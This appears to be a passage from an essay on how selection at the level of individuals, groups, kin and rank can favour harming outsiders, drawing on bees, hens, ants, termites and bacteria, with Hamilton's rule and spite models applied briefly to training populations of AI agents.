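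The genetic evidence supports selection but doesn't settle which traits it favored. In 2017, Avalos and colleagues compared 30 male bees from Puerto Rico with 30 Africanized bees from Mexico and 30 European bees from the United States, and found signs of selection at many places in the Puerto Rican bees' genome. At most of them, several versions of the DNA had become common, which suggests that selection worked on variation the bees already had. They found no sign of the interbreeding with local European bees that others had suggested.

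Genetti and Corbett-Detig reanalysed the same 30 Puerto Rican bees with a method that traces each stretch of DNA to African or European ancestors. On average, about 65% of the bees' DNA was European. Selection seemed to have favoured European ancestry in 14 regions, where it made up 87% to 100% of the DNA, and African ancestry in seven others. Simulations without selection, in which a single mated queen founded the island population, produced only about one false signal per genome. So chance and a small founding population are unlikely to explain all 21 regions.

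Some of the 14 regions contain plausible genes for gentleness. One includes the gene for a serotonin receptor that affects aggression in several other animals. Another, next to the gene *FOXO*, is almost entirely European. But it is almost entirely European in the Mesoamerican bees too, and they are still aggressive, so it can't explain the difference between the two populations by itself. Only one region appears in both studies of the same bees, perhaps because their methods detect different traces of selection, which leaves little certainty about any particular gene. Genetti and Corbett-Detig say their results are not definitive evidence that these variants helped the bees adapt.

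The Puerto Rican bees still come closest in nature to making premise 4 fail, because people seem to have selected against harming outsiders by destroying the colonies that did it. The bees became less aggressive toward people, but in laboratory trials they still groomed off mites and bit them without provocation, which Italian bees did not do. A colony's treatment of one kind of outsider is therefore a poor guide to its treatment of another.

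### Hens selected by the cage

Several causes acted at once in Puerto Rico, and there was no second island for comparison. Poultry breeders have more control. Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to prevent this. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* cites mortality of 22% to 37% in crossbred hens with intact beaks and 2% to 3% in hens of the same crosses with trimmed beaks. It also reports that the genes of a hen's cage-mates account for 33% to 76% of the heritable variation in how long she survives. A breeder who looks only at each hen's own record will miss much of that variation.

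*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding programme that began in 1982. The programme caged hens with the same father together, and kept or rejected each family as a unit according to how the cage performed. Yearly mortality in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. In the sixth generation, mortality was 9.1% among hens from an unselected line that lived alone and so could not be pecked by others. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

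Those figures compare the selected line with its own past, and conditions might have changed between years. In a companion paper on the birds' behaviour, Craig and Muir (1996) directly compared selected hens, hens from the unselected line and hens from a commercial strain, housed in cages of 12 with one stock per cage. The selected hens fought less than the unselected ones, and the commercial hens fought most. A real fall in aggression among cage-mates is therefore the most likely explanation for Muir's mortality figures.

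Keeping relatives together probably helped. In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) compared kin groups of quail with random groups, selecting for survival and for weight at 43 days. Weight rose ten times as fast in the kin groups, and mortality was lower, at 6.6% against 8.5%. The equation with $r$ predicts this, because relatives resemble each other and groups of relatives therefore differ more from one another.

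In a popular version of the hen experiment, ProSocial World (2016) says that Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage and produced hyper-aggressive birds that killed most of their cage-mates. Muir's 1996 results, however, come from an experiment that selected whole families and compared them with an unselected line. They show that selection by cage can reduce aggression, but they can't show that selecting individual hens increases it.

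Muir's programme did not test how the birds treated strangers. The cages were separate, so no hen could help her own family by injuring members of another. She could harm only her own cage-mates, as A does when it robs its team-mate in the four-agent example.

Craig and Muir staged contests between pairs of birds, some of them from different lines. Selected and unselected hens did not differ, but selected males were more aggressive than unselected males and tended to dominate them, even though the selected line had become peaceful in the home cage. This doesn't establish hostility toward outsiders, since the selected males might have been just as aggressive toward males of their own line. The programme had scored families on survival and eggs, so it hadn't selected directly for how males fight.

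### What decides the direction

Selection on groups can increase or decrease a trait, including aggression. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes an early experiment on flour beetles in which Michael Wade selected some sets of groups for larger populations and others for smaller ones, and both responded. Where predators raid hives for honey, a colony that stings readily may survive when a gentle one would not, so the covariance between stinging and colony fitness is positive. The covariance is negative where people destroy the hives that sting them. Pecking declined in Muir's cages because it hurt the group.

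Colony-level selection therefore raises or lowers aggression depending on what helps the colony survive and reproduce. It favours attacks on other colonies only if the attacking colony gains something from them, such as food, territory or a weaker rival. The Argentine ants at Lake Hodges had a border to defend, whereas Muir's hens could not reach the hens in the next cage and had nothing to gain from attacking them.

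## How insect colonies recognise outsiders and when they tolerate them

Ants can tell nestmates from outsiders, as premise 2 requires, and they do so mainly by the scent of waxy compounds called hydrocarbons that coat their bodies. This coating probably evolved to keep insects from drying out and to keep microbes off, and only later became a recognition cue (Brandt, van Wilgenburg and colleagues, 2009, *The scent of supercolonies*).

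### From body wax to a bite

*The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* (Van Wilgenburg, Mariotta and Tsutsui, 2022) describes how ants recognise outsiders. Each ant makes its own blend of hydrocarbons, which depends mostly on its genes. Nestmates mix their blends into a common colony scent by grooming and brushing against one another and by passing food from mouth to mouth. Biologists believe that a worker learns this scent after she emerges from her pupa. Her memory of it is called a template. When she meets another ant of her species, she compares its scent with the template and usually attacks if the two differ too much.

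Carpenter ants can tell a foreign scent from a nestmate's in a fraction of a second. In *Rapid Decision-Making with Side-Specific Perceptual Discrimination in Ants*, ten restrained ants did not react to the scent of nestmates, but all ten opened their jaws within 160 milliseconds of encountering a foreign scent.

According to *Changes in the Hydrocarbon Proportions of Colony Odor*, paper wasps learn their colony's scent from the nest itself within a few hours of emerging. Wasps kept with nestmates but without the nest do not learn to recognise them. The review *Pheromone-Mediated Social Organization and Pest Management of the Red Imported Fire Ant* describes adult fire ant workers that keep updating their templates as the colony's scent changes with its surroundings and membership.

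Because workers judge by scent, they can mistake kin for strangers. Scientific American describes harvester ant queens that clone ants of another species, *Messor structor*. When researchers put some of the clones into an ordinary *M. structor* colony, the residents killed them. The clones looked nearly identical to the residents but carried the scent of the colony that had raised them.

Air pollution can also make ants attack their own nestmates. *Oxidizing pollutants can disrupt nestmate recognition in ants* describes an experiment in which researchers exposed single harvester ants to ozone, which can break down hydrocarbons, and returned them to their nestmates. When the ozone level had been 100 parts per billion or more, the nestmates butted, bit and threatened the returning ants. The exposed ants hardly ever fought back, presumably because their nestmates still had the usual smell.

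### Where a worker draws the line

Nestmates never smell exactly alike, and a stranger may smell almost like one. A worker needs a threshold, the largest difference from the colony's smell that she will accept. She attacks nestmates if it is too low and lets intruders in if it is too high.

In this invented example, each ant gets a score for how much its scent differs from the template. Nestmates score 2 on average and intruders score 5, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Of 1,000 ants that reach the entrance, 990 are nestmates and 10 are intruders. Attacking a nestmate does the colony 1 unit of harm. The last two columns give the total harm from both kinds of mistake, calculated from unrounded figures, if each admitted intruder does 20 units of harm or 200.

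| Workers attack above | Nestmates attacked | Intruders admitted | Total cost, 20 per intruder | Total cost, 200 per intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 157 | 0.2 | 162 | 203 |
| 3.5 | 66 | 0.7 | 80 | 200 |
| 4.0 | 23 | 1.6 | 54 | 340 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 3.1 | 68 | 623 |

The best threshold is the point at which tightening it slightly would cost as much in attacks on nestmates as it would save in intruders kept out. With these bell curves, that point is

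$$t^* = 3.5 + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{n_N\,c_N}{n_I\,c_I}$$

where $n_N$ and $n_I$ are the numbers of nestmates and intruders, and $c_N$ and $c_I$ are the costs of a mistake about each. The best threshold is about 4.0 if an intruder costs 20 units and about 3.3 if it costs 200. Ten times as many intruders would lower it by about as much as a tenfold rise in cost. So when robbers become more common or more damaging, a colony does better by being stricter, even though its workers will attack more of their own nestmates.

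Moving the threshold can reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. To reduce both, nestmates and intruders have to smell more different, or the ants have to perceive the difference more sharply. If intruders in the example scored 6 on average, a threshold of 4 would let in 2.3% of them instead of 16%, without increasing attacks on nestmates.

In real colonies, the threshold for rejecting an ant as an outsider varies from worker to worker. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* models recognition as the combined result of many workers' responses, with each worker's threshold depending on which ants it has met. It cites evidence that workers with jobs outside the nest are more aggressive than those with jobs inside, so how an outsider is treated depends partly on which worker finds it.

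### Making nestmates smell foreign

Biologists had long known that colonies with different hydrocarbons tend to fight, but this did not prove that the hydrocarbons caused the fighting. Brandt and colleagues tested this by changing the scent of Argentine ants. They synthesised seven hydrocarbons, most of which occurred in different amounts in supercolonies that fight each other. They mixed these with natural hydrocarbons from nestmates, coated the inside of a vial with the mixture and shook a live ant in the vial. Each treated ant then spent five minutes in a dish with ten of her nestmates.

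The researchers ran 1,950 of these trials with ants from five Californian supercolonies, including the one at Lake Hodges. Workers attacked nestmates treated with any of the synthetic hydrocarbons more often than they attacked control ants. Some controls carried only nestmates' hydrocarbons, while others also carried a hydrocarbon that Argentine ants do not have. The extra hydrocarbon provoked no more aggression, even at five times the dose. So neither the shaking nor the mere presence of an unfamiliar chemical explains the attacks.

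Brandt and colleagues doubt that treated ants were attacked because they smelled like prey. Prey should provoke every colony, but the response to a given compound varied from one supercolony to another. Raising the dose of one compound fivefold led to more attacks among ants from Cottonwood but not among ants from Lake Skinner. A mixture of five compounds provoked all five supercolonies, but it also contained five times as much added hydrocarbon as the single-compound treatments, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

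This experiment reverses the membership swap described earlier. The ant still belongs to the same colony, but changing only her cue is enough to make her nestmates hostile to her.

### A month in a foreign colony

Clonal raider ants reproduce without mating, so researchers can raise genetically identical workers and choose which lines to mix. Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe* describes how Tiphaine Bailly and colleagues used them to test whether ants can learn to accept strangers. When the team put single ants from one line into colonies of another, the residents consistently attacked. The team then moved young ants, whose own scent was still faint, into foreign colonies. After a month, the transplanted ants smelled like their hosts and, like ants born in the colony, showed no aggression toward them.

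In *Tolerance toward foreigners in ants requires chronic exposure for establishment*, Bailly, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report that ants stopped attacking the genetic line that had fostered them but did not become more tolerant of strangers in general. In *Rapid Decision-Making with Side-Specific Perceptual Discrimination in Ants*, carpenter ants also became less aggressive toward a particular colony after 18 to 24 hours of exposure to its scent.

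Tolerance faded when the fostered ants lost contact with their hosts. Aggression returned within about a week according to Rockefeller University, or two weeks according to Bailly and colleagues' abstract. The ants' scent also drifted back toward its original form, and their former hosts eventually attacked them. Occasional meetings preserved tolerance for more than a month, but the same schedule of meetings could not create it.

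The fostered ants were still tolerant after five days without contact. Ordinary sensory fatigue fades within minutes or hours, so the ants had probably formed a lasting memory of the foreign scent. Some of the adjustment may take place in the antennae. *Exposure to non-nestmate odors changes the odorant receptor profile in Acromyrmex echinatior* describes a change in the antennal odorant receptors of leaf-cutting ants after three days with a foreign scent.

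Ants fostered away from their kin since they were eggs still accepted ants of their own genotype. Rockefeller University interprets this as evidence of an intrinsic sense of kin, but the ants might instead have learned their genotype's scent from their own bodies.

### How colonies avoid war

Colonies of the same species usually fight each other far less than those at Lake Hodges. *From inter-group conflict to inter-group cooperation* (Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson, 2022) concludes that mass combat within a species is relatively rare among social insects. Workers use their stings, jaws and chemical sprays mainly against predators and robbers from other species, and in many of the most conspicuous battles a colony is defending itself against such robbers.

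Colonies often avoid each other. Army ants raid other species but keep away from other colonies of their own species. A colony with a fixed nest can't move away from its neighbours as easily, but its workers can forage at different hours or keep off the neighbours' trails. Wood ants maintain established borders with little aggression because both sides avoid the land between them, while weaver ants defend their borders more fiercely.

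Other ants settle disputes by display. Honeypot ants line up along a contested border and adopt threatening postures. Pavement ants push and sometimes fight, but few are injured or die. The number of workers a colony can send to the border is a reliable sign of its strength, so the smaller colony may give up territory without fighting.

Familiarity does not always make ants more peaceful. Many territorial animals are less aggressive toward neighbours they know than toward strangers, which biologists call the "dear enemy" effect. Ants more often treat neighbours more aggressively than strangers. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that a worker from a distant colony rarely visits and poses little threat, whereas one from a neighbouring colony is a competitor whose colony may attack. The fostered raider ants also had repeated contact with foreigners, but they shared a nest with them instead of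 competing across a border.

When two termite colonies of similar size meet and neither can easily destroy the other, they may merge. One or more of the breeding termites usually die, but the combined colony competes better, and workers from either side may later become breeders. An army ant colony that has lost its queen may also join a neighbouring colony, which is likely to be related to it.

In other species, separate nests exchange workers, young and food. Among wood ants, this helps new nests survive and evens out differences in resources. Such networks tend to form where queens start new nests close to home and take workers with them, so that neighbouring nests are related. Relatedness favours sharing, but relatives that live close together also compete, and in a model by Rodrigues and colleagues these two effects cancel out.

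The desert termite *Pterotermes occidentis* is the clearest case of recognition without hostility. In *Lack of aggression and apparent altruism towards intruders in a primitive termite* (2016), Cooney, Vitikainen and colleagues put single termites among 15 members of a foreign colony, and put control termites into groups from their own colony. In 15 trials of each kind, residents butted the foreigners no more than they butted the controls, but groomed them significantly more. Butting was the only potentially aggressive behaviour the researchers saw. Four days later, the residents groomed the foreigners no more than the controls.

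The residents must have detected a difference, since they groomed the foreigners more, but this was not necessarily for the foreigners' benefit. Grooming may spread the colony's scent over a newcomer until it smells like a member. If so, a termite that returns home after four days away should also receive extra grooming. Returning termites were groomed somewhat more than the controls, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cooney and colleagues also suggest that residents may groom strangers to protect themselves from germs.

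These termites may have less reason than ants to fight. Several colonies often live in the same tree and may run into each other as they dig. In related species, peaceful mergers can improve a colony's survival and give workers a chance to breed. A worker that may one day reproduce has more to lose by dying in battle than a sterile ant. Such a termite can recognise outsiders but gains little by harming them, so premise 2 can hold while premise 3 fails.

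### Peace inside a supercolony

Argentine ant supercolonies are the most extreme case of cooperation between nests. In South America, the species forms colonies a few metres to several hundred metres across. Where people have introduced it, supercolonies can extend for hundreds or thousands of kilometres and even across continents.

In *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant*, Mothapo and Wossler (2011) paired workers from eight sites in the Western Cape of South Africa to see whether they would fight. Pairs that included a worker from one nest, Elim 3, fought in 62 of 80 tests, compared with 21 of 280 tests for all other pairs. Elim 3 ants fought even ants from other nests at Elim, while ants from much more distant sites mostly ignored one another. Scent differences followed the same division, and Mothapo and Wossler concluded that the region has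 two supercolonies, probably from at least two separate introductions.

Biologists disagree about how the fighting between nests disappeared. One explanation is that the species lost much of its genetic variety when only a few founders reached a new continent. The founders' descendants would then produce similar scents, making it harder for workers to tell one nest from another (Eyer, Shults and colleagues, 2021, *Divide and conquer*). Another explanation is that many invasive ants have several queens per nest, which mixes more scents into the colony's own and may lead workers to accept a wider range.

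The second explanation does not fit every species. *Discrimination against foreign male and female reproductives in complex insect families* found that, in the ant *Formica exsecta*, how well ants discriminated was not associated with whether their nest had one queen or many. Having many queens could still matter for another reason, according to Rodrigues and colleagues. If a nest has many queens and new nests form next door, a worker is not much more closely related to her own nest than to its neighbours, so she has less to gain by fighting them.

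Diet was another possible explanation, since food can alter the ants' scent. Van Wilgenburg and colleagues fed flies, cockroaches, crickets or egg to 32 wild nests of the large Californian supercolony for four weeks. None of the nests began to fight other ants from their own supercolony, and all remained hostile to ants from Lake Skinner. In the laboratory, where the diets were more extreme, only the cricket diet made fights between supercolonies less severe, and those fights remained frequent. In earlier work, eating brown-banded cockroaches caused nestmates to attack each other within minutes. There is little evidence, however, that diet could have united a colony.

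Argentine ants still recognise and attack ants from other supercolonies at the borders, so the tolerance between nests of the same supercolony can't be due to a loss of either ability or readiness to fight. More likely, each supercolony grew from a single introduction and its nests never diverged enough to become foreign to one another. Reduced genetic variety would help explain why their scents stayed so similar.

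An ant species can also invade new territory while its colonies keep fighting each other. Eyer and colleagues studied the dark rover ant, another South American species, around two houses in Texas. They found a separate colony about every 2.5 metres, and workers from different colonies attacked each other. Workers were more aggressive when their colonies differed more genetically, but the overall difference in scent did not predict aggression. Perhaps only a few hydrocarbons matter, which would fit the experiments by Brandt and colleagues.

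Peace inside a supercolony may not last. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that some nests could produce only new queens and males while relying on workers from other nests. Such nests would leave more offspring than those that raised their share of workers, and they could spread along a whole coast until too few workers remained. This remains a prediction, and any decay is probably slow, given how long Argentine ants have lived in California. Smaller networks of nests appear to be stable.

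### Rejection without selection for it

Researchers can watch bacteria evolve, but they can't rerun the history of a supercolony to see how its members came to reject outsiders. Cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* swarm in groups. When they starve, thousands gather into a fruiting body and some turn into hardy spores. Two genetically identical colonies placed a short distance apart will grow toward each other and merge.

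Olaya Rendueles, Gregory Velicer and colleagues let many bacterial populations with nearly identical ancestors evolve separately. *Indirect evolution of social fitness inequalities and facultative social exploitation* (Nair, Fiegna and Velicer, 2018) describes the procedure. Each population spread across its own plate for two weeks, then the researchers moved a small sample from its outer edge to a fresh plate and repeated the process. This favoured bacteria that did well at the expanding edge. Because the populations never met, selection could not favour bacteria for rejecting other populations.

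Many populations became incompatible anyway, some abruptly and others gradually. *Researchers uncover new clues to help explain kin discrimination* (2015) reports that colonies failed to merge in about two thirds of cases in one set of tests, and in about half of cases where both had grown under the same conditions. Rendueles and colleagues compare the process to languages becoming mutually unintelligible after their speakers separate. In Taylor's *Evolution of Kin Discrimination*, Velicer attributes the reduced cooperation to complex social systems that had evolved independently.

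Separated strains can also fare unequally when they mix. Nair and colleagues paired evolved strains that made similar numbers of spores on their own. When the two starved together, the winner produced on average more than ten times as many spores as the loser. In some pairs the winner made more spores than it did alone, which Nair and colleagues call social exploitation. None of the strains had starved during the evolution experiment, so this advantage was also a by-product.

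Wild *Myxococcus* populations are harder to interpret because incompatible strains live close together. *Competitive Interactions Between Incompatible Mutants of the Social Bacterium Myxococcus xanthus DK1622* cites a centimetre-scale soil sample in which 78 isolates fell into 45 incompatible types. Because these strains can meet, selection could favour rejection directly. When cells touch, they can join their outer membranes and exchange material, including toxins that kill a partner lacking the matching immunity gene. *Sibling Rivalry in Myxococcus xanthus Is Mediated by Kin Recognition* (Dey et al., 2016) proposes that recognition evolved because contact with non-kin can be lethal.

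Membrane exchange alone does not explain most of the rejection. In *Kin discrimination and outer membrane exchange in Myxococcus xanthus*, Cossey, Yu and colleagues (2019) disabled the exchange in wild strains and tested 33 incompatible pairs, all of which remained incompatible. *Aggregative chimeric multicellularity in the absence of lethal kin discrimination* describes experiments that also disabled a second system for delivering toxins, which ended the antagonism between many strains. Removing a third kind of toxin gene stopped the remaining killing. So wild strains seem to have several overlapping ways to kill each other.

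The toxins explain how strains harm each other, but not why the toxin genes spread. The genes lie in stretches of DNA left by viruses, and different strains may have acquired different viruses by chance. Cossey and colleagues say that the evolutionary causes of such discrimination in nature are often unclear. A more direct test would let some populations evolve in contact and keep others apart. If the populations in contact rejected each other more strongly, selection for rejection would be the likely reason. If they did not, separation alone could explain the rejection, just as it could explain why two teams of AI agents that trained apart fail to work together.

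## When selection favours harming others

The bacteria that Velicer and colleagues kept apart came to reject one another although nothing had selected them for it. Selection can also favour harm directly, and biologists derive the conditions from the theory of helping that W. D. Hamilton published in 1963 and 1964. A trait that makes its bearers help others spreads when

$$RB > C$$

In this condition, known as Hamilton's rule, $C$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $B$ is the number of extra offspring the recipient raises as a result, and $R$ is the recipient's relatedness to the helper. If $R$ is one half, for example, an animal that gives up one offspring must enable its relative to raise more than two extra.

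An attack makes $B$ negative. Since the attacker still pays a positive cost, the rule can hold only if $R$ is negative as well. That is possible because relatedness is a comparison with the rest of the population. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* writes it as

$$R = \frac{Q - \bar{Q}}{1 - \bar{Q}}$$

where $Q$ is the probability that actor and recipient carry the same version of the gene, and $\bar{Q}$ is that probability for two random members of the population. If random pairs match 30% of the time but the attacker and its victim only 10%, $R$ is −2/7. The attacker could then pay up to 2 offspring to cost the victim 7.

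### One agent against all the others

In a small population, an agent's relatedness to the others is negative even if none of them is unusual. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, explains why. An individual's average relatedness to a population of $N$, including itself, has to be zero. It is related to itself by 1, so

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}R = 0, \qquad R = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

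The same number follows from scores, with no genetics. Suppose selection acts on an agent's score minus the average score of the other $N-1$ agents, and the agent pays $c$ points to make one rival lose $h$. Its own score falls by $c$ and the others' average falls by $h/(N-1)$. The attack therefore pays when

$$\frac{h}{N-1} > c$$

which is Hamilton's rule with $B = -h$ and $R = -1/(N-1)$. If the rival loses 10 points, the most worth paying is 10 when there are only two agents, about 0.53 when there are twenty and about 0.01 when there are a thousand. In a pair, the attacker gets the whole advantage of its rival's loss. Among a thousand, it shares the advantage with 998 bystanders who paid nothing.

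Hamilton saw in 1970, after discussions with George Price, that relatedness could be negative in this way. He thought it mattered little, because populations small enough to favour much harm would soon die out, and he called spite the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". Schaffer (1988) reached the result through game theory in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once everyone uses it. Schaffer showed that in a finite population such a strategy serves partly to lower competitors' payoffs, and more so in smaller populations.

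Patel and colleagues, who count surviving offspring instead of points, class such indiscriminate harm as selfish because the attacker, like the bystanders, faces less competition when a rival does worse. They call harm spiteful only if the attacker targets victims less similar to itself than the bystanders are.

A small population with relative scoring can therefore favour indiscriminate aggression, but hostility toward outsiders needs something more.

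### Competing teams

Copying whole teams can supply it. Suppose there are $G$ teams of equal size, and selection acts on a team's total score minus the average total of the other $G-1$. A member that pays $c$ to cost an outsider $h$ helps its team when

$$\frac{h}{G-1} > c$$

Harming a team-mate lowers the team's total by $c + h$, so selection never favours it. The condition no longer depends on the number of agents, only on the number of teams. The table gives the largest number of points worth giving up to make an outsider lose 10.

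| Agents | Selected one by one | In ten teams | In two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 10 |

A developer can't rely on a large population to remove the incentive to harm others. A thousand agents split into two teams have as much reason to harm the other team as two lone agents have to harm each other.

If agents compete in teams but selection still compares individuals, an agent that harms the other team also helps its own team-mates, who are competitors too. Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, apply Schaffer's criterion to two groups of $n$ players. Each player chooses how much effort to spend, a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and every member of the winning group gets a prize $Q$. Team-mates therefore benefit from a player's effort without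 having to make it themselves. The stable effort per player is $Q/(4n-2)$, compared with $Q/4n$ for players who care only about their own payoff. For a prize of 24 points and teams of two, that is 4 points rather than 3. The difference almost disappears in larger teams.

Konrad and Morath also find that a range of preferences would produce the stable effort. In teams of two, a player could value its partner's points at a third of its own and be indifferent to its opponents, or it could be indifferent to its partner and value each point an opponent loses at a sixth of a point of its own. Both kinds of player exert the same effort, so selection for effort does not determine whether the winners are loyal to their partners or malicious toward their opponents.

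### Selection by rank

Developers often copy the top scorers instead of measuring each agent's distance from the average. Harming another agent then helps only if it changes the ranking. Suppose a developer copies only the best of a thousand agents, and the first three score 95, 90 and 80. The runner-up can take first place by lowering the leader's score by 10 points, provided that it loses fewer than 5 points itself. If agents were compared with the average, the same attack would benefit the runner-up only if it lost no more than about 0.01 points. Attacking the agent in 500th place would not help the runner-up at all. Selection by rank therefore makes harm pointless for most agents but very useful to a few, whose best targets are the rivals just above the cut-off.

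When luck also affects who wins, one attack can make the next more worthwhile. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) models a contest for a single prize in which a contestant's chance of winning is its own strength divided by everyone's combined strength. If ten contestants each have a strength of 10, each has a 10% chance. If one of them then attacks its rivals in turn, weakening each by 5, the first attack raises its chance from 10% to 10.5%, and the ninth raises it from 16.7% to 18.2%, a gain nearly three times as large. If every attack takes the same effort, a contestant therefore does best to attack either nobody or everybody. As before, contestants who attack nobody also benefit from the victims' weakness.

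Selection can also compare each agent only with the opponent it has just played. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) summarises a model of this kind that Morgan and Steiglitz proposed in 2003:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i \sum_j (g_{ij} - g_{ji})\,x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population using strategy $i$, and $g_{ij}$ is the payoff to $i$ against $j$. A strategy grows if its users get higher payoffs than their opponents on average, even if both sides do badly. Giving up $c$ to reduce an opponent's payoff by $h$ is then worthwhile whenever $h > c$, whatever the size of the population. The standard equation does not include the opponent's payoff, and under it Morgan and Steiglitz's kind of spite cannot evolve.

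### The scale of competition

A population of a thousand can therefore behave like a population of two. Gardner and Stuart West built a general theory on this point in a chapter of Gardner's thesis, which they also published as *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004). They call the share of competition that takes place among neighbours $a$. An individual's fitness is then its success divided by that of its average competitor:

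$$w = \frac{S_{\text{own}}}{a\,S_{\text{local}} + (1-a)\,S_{\text{global}}}$$

In a very large population, selection favours an agent that gives up $c$ points to lower a neighbour's score by $h$ points when $ah/(n-1) > c$, where $n$ is the size of the neighbourhood and $a$ is the share of competition that is local. In a neighbourhood of five with $h = 10$, the agent benefits if it gives up fewer than 2.5 points when all competition is local, or fewer than 1.25 when half of it is. If every agent competes equally with the whole population, harming a neighbour is not worth giving up any points.

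An attacker gets ahead of its neighbours but drags the neighbourhood down, so selection favours attacking when competition is local. Global competition can favour helping, because a helper falls behind its neighbours but may lift the whole neighbourhood above the rest of the population. On this basis, Gardner answers Hamilton's doubts by arguing that the tiny population spite needs is the set of competitors, which can be tiny even within a thriving species.

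Male fig wasps are an example. In some species the wingless males hatch, mate and die inside a single fig, and have jaws that can behead a rival. The females fly off to lay their eggs elsewhere, so the males compete locally for mates while the females compete much more widely for figs. Fighting increases sharply when there are fewer males in a fig, as the formula predicts. When Gardner wrote, nobody had tested whether the males spare their brothers. If they don't, Patel and colleagues would class the fighting as extreme selfishness.

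Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, found the same effect in a model of firms. A firm that produces more than its most profitable amount pushes down the market price, which hurts its own profits and its rivals'. If there are $n$ firms in each market and $N$ in all, and firms imitate whoever earns more than average, the profit margin settles at

$$\frac{p - c}{p} = \frac{N-n}{\varepsilon\,n\,(N-1)}$$

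where $p$ is the price, $c$ is now the cost of making one unit, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Take markets of two firms with $\varepsilon = 1$. With endless separate markets, the margin is half the price, the same as ordinary profit-seeking would give. With two markets it falls to a third, and with only one it falls to zero. The firms are hurting one another, but their customers get cheaper goods. Selection for harming rivals is not always bad for everyone else.

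### Sparing those who share the trait

An attacker may also leave more for bystanders who carry the same trait. Gardner extends Hamilton's rule to cover them:

$$R_1B + R_2D > C$$

$R_1$ is the attacker's relatedness to the victim, and $B$ is the victim's benefit, which is negative. $R_2$ is the attacker's relatedness to the third party, and $D$ is the third party's benefit. Some parasitic wasps lay one male and one female egg in a host insect, and each egg divides into many identical larvae. A few larvae develop early, never breed, and kill siblings of the opposite sex, which leaves more of the host for their identical siblings to eat.

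Whether attackers spare each other makes a large difference as attacking becomes more common. In an invented population of twenty otherwise equal agents, each attacker gives up $c$ points to make another agent lose 10. Attacking spreads if attackers score higher on average than the other agents. The table shows the largest $c$ at which it spreads.

| Carriers | Attack anyone | Attack only non-carriers |
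|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10 |
| 15 | 0.53 | 30 |

If $m$ agents carry the trait, the right-hand column is $10m/(20-m)$. Ten carriers that spare one another can give up as much as a team of ten in a contest between two teams. Attackers that hit carriers and non-carriers alike gain nothing from the trait becoming common, because a growing share of their victims are fellow carriers.

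The right-hand column also shows why such a trait has trouble spreading at first. A single carrier has no other carriers to spare from attack, so attacking must barely reduce its own fitness. Local competition helps the trait spread, because a trait that is rare overall may by chance be common in one small group. In a training run, a developer could also make the trait common by copying its first carrier for an unrelated skill.

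Many bacteria, like *Myxococcus*, make toxins that spare clones with the matching immunity gene. If $k$ is the share of neighbours that are clones, Gardner calculates the relatedness to the victims as

$$R = -\frac{ak}{1-ak}$$

A bacterium's relatedness to its victims becomes more negative as clones become more common among its neighbours, but a bacterium surrounded only by clones has no victims. Toxin production should therefore be highest when clones make up an intermediate share of the neighbours.

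Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, tested these predictions with a toxin-producing strain and a sensitive strain. They grew the bacteria in sets of six tubes, with either one strain in each tube or an equal mixture of both in every tube. To make competition global, they pooled the six tubes before picking the colonies that would start the next round, so more productive tubes contributed more. To make it local, they let every tube contribute equally. They ran the whole experiment six times, for five rounds each time.

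Producers did better in mixed tubes than in single-strain tubes, and better under local than under global competition. In single-strain tubes with global competition, the sensitive strain grew faster and took over every population, but the toxin had no victims in those tubes, so this result reflects only the growth that producers lose by making it. In mixed tubes, producers gained under both kinds of competition, and the scale of competition seemed to matter less. The experiment is therefore better evidence that selection favours harm only when victims are within reach than that local competition favours it. In separate tests, producers could spread from 1% of a mixed population but not when they were much rarer, which fits the difficulty harmful traits have in becoming established.

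Discrimination can also sustain harm in populations so large that $-1/(N-1)$ is almost zero. *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) models the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Spiteful players in the model offer 10% and demand 50%. Prejudiced players raise their offers to one another and lower their demands by the same amount. If that amount is less than 20 percentage points, two prejudiced and spiteful players still refuse each other's offers. At 20 points, the offer and the demand both reach 30%, so they accept each other's offers while still refusing low offers from outsiders. Spite abruptly becomes the dominant behaviour at this threshold, and the jump is sharper in larger populations. Patra and colleagues set the strength of the prejudice themselves, so their model does not explain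 how it would become that strong.

### When relatives are also rivals

Relatives that live close together also compete, and in 1992 the biologist Peter Taylor showed that in the simplest model this exactly cancels the advantage of helping them. Rodrigues and colleagues restate the model. A very large population lives in patches, each with a fixed number of breeding places. Breeders produce many offspring and die. Some offspring stay, the rest leave for random patches, and all of them then compete for places. If a breeder pays $c$ to give its neighbours $b$, helping spreads when

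$$-c + br - (b-c)\,\varphi^2 r' > 0$$

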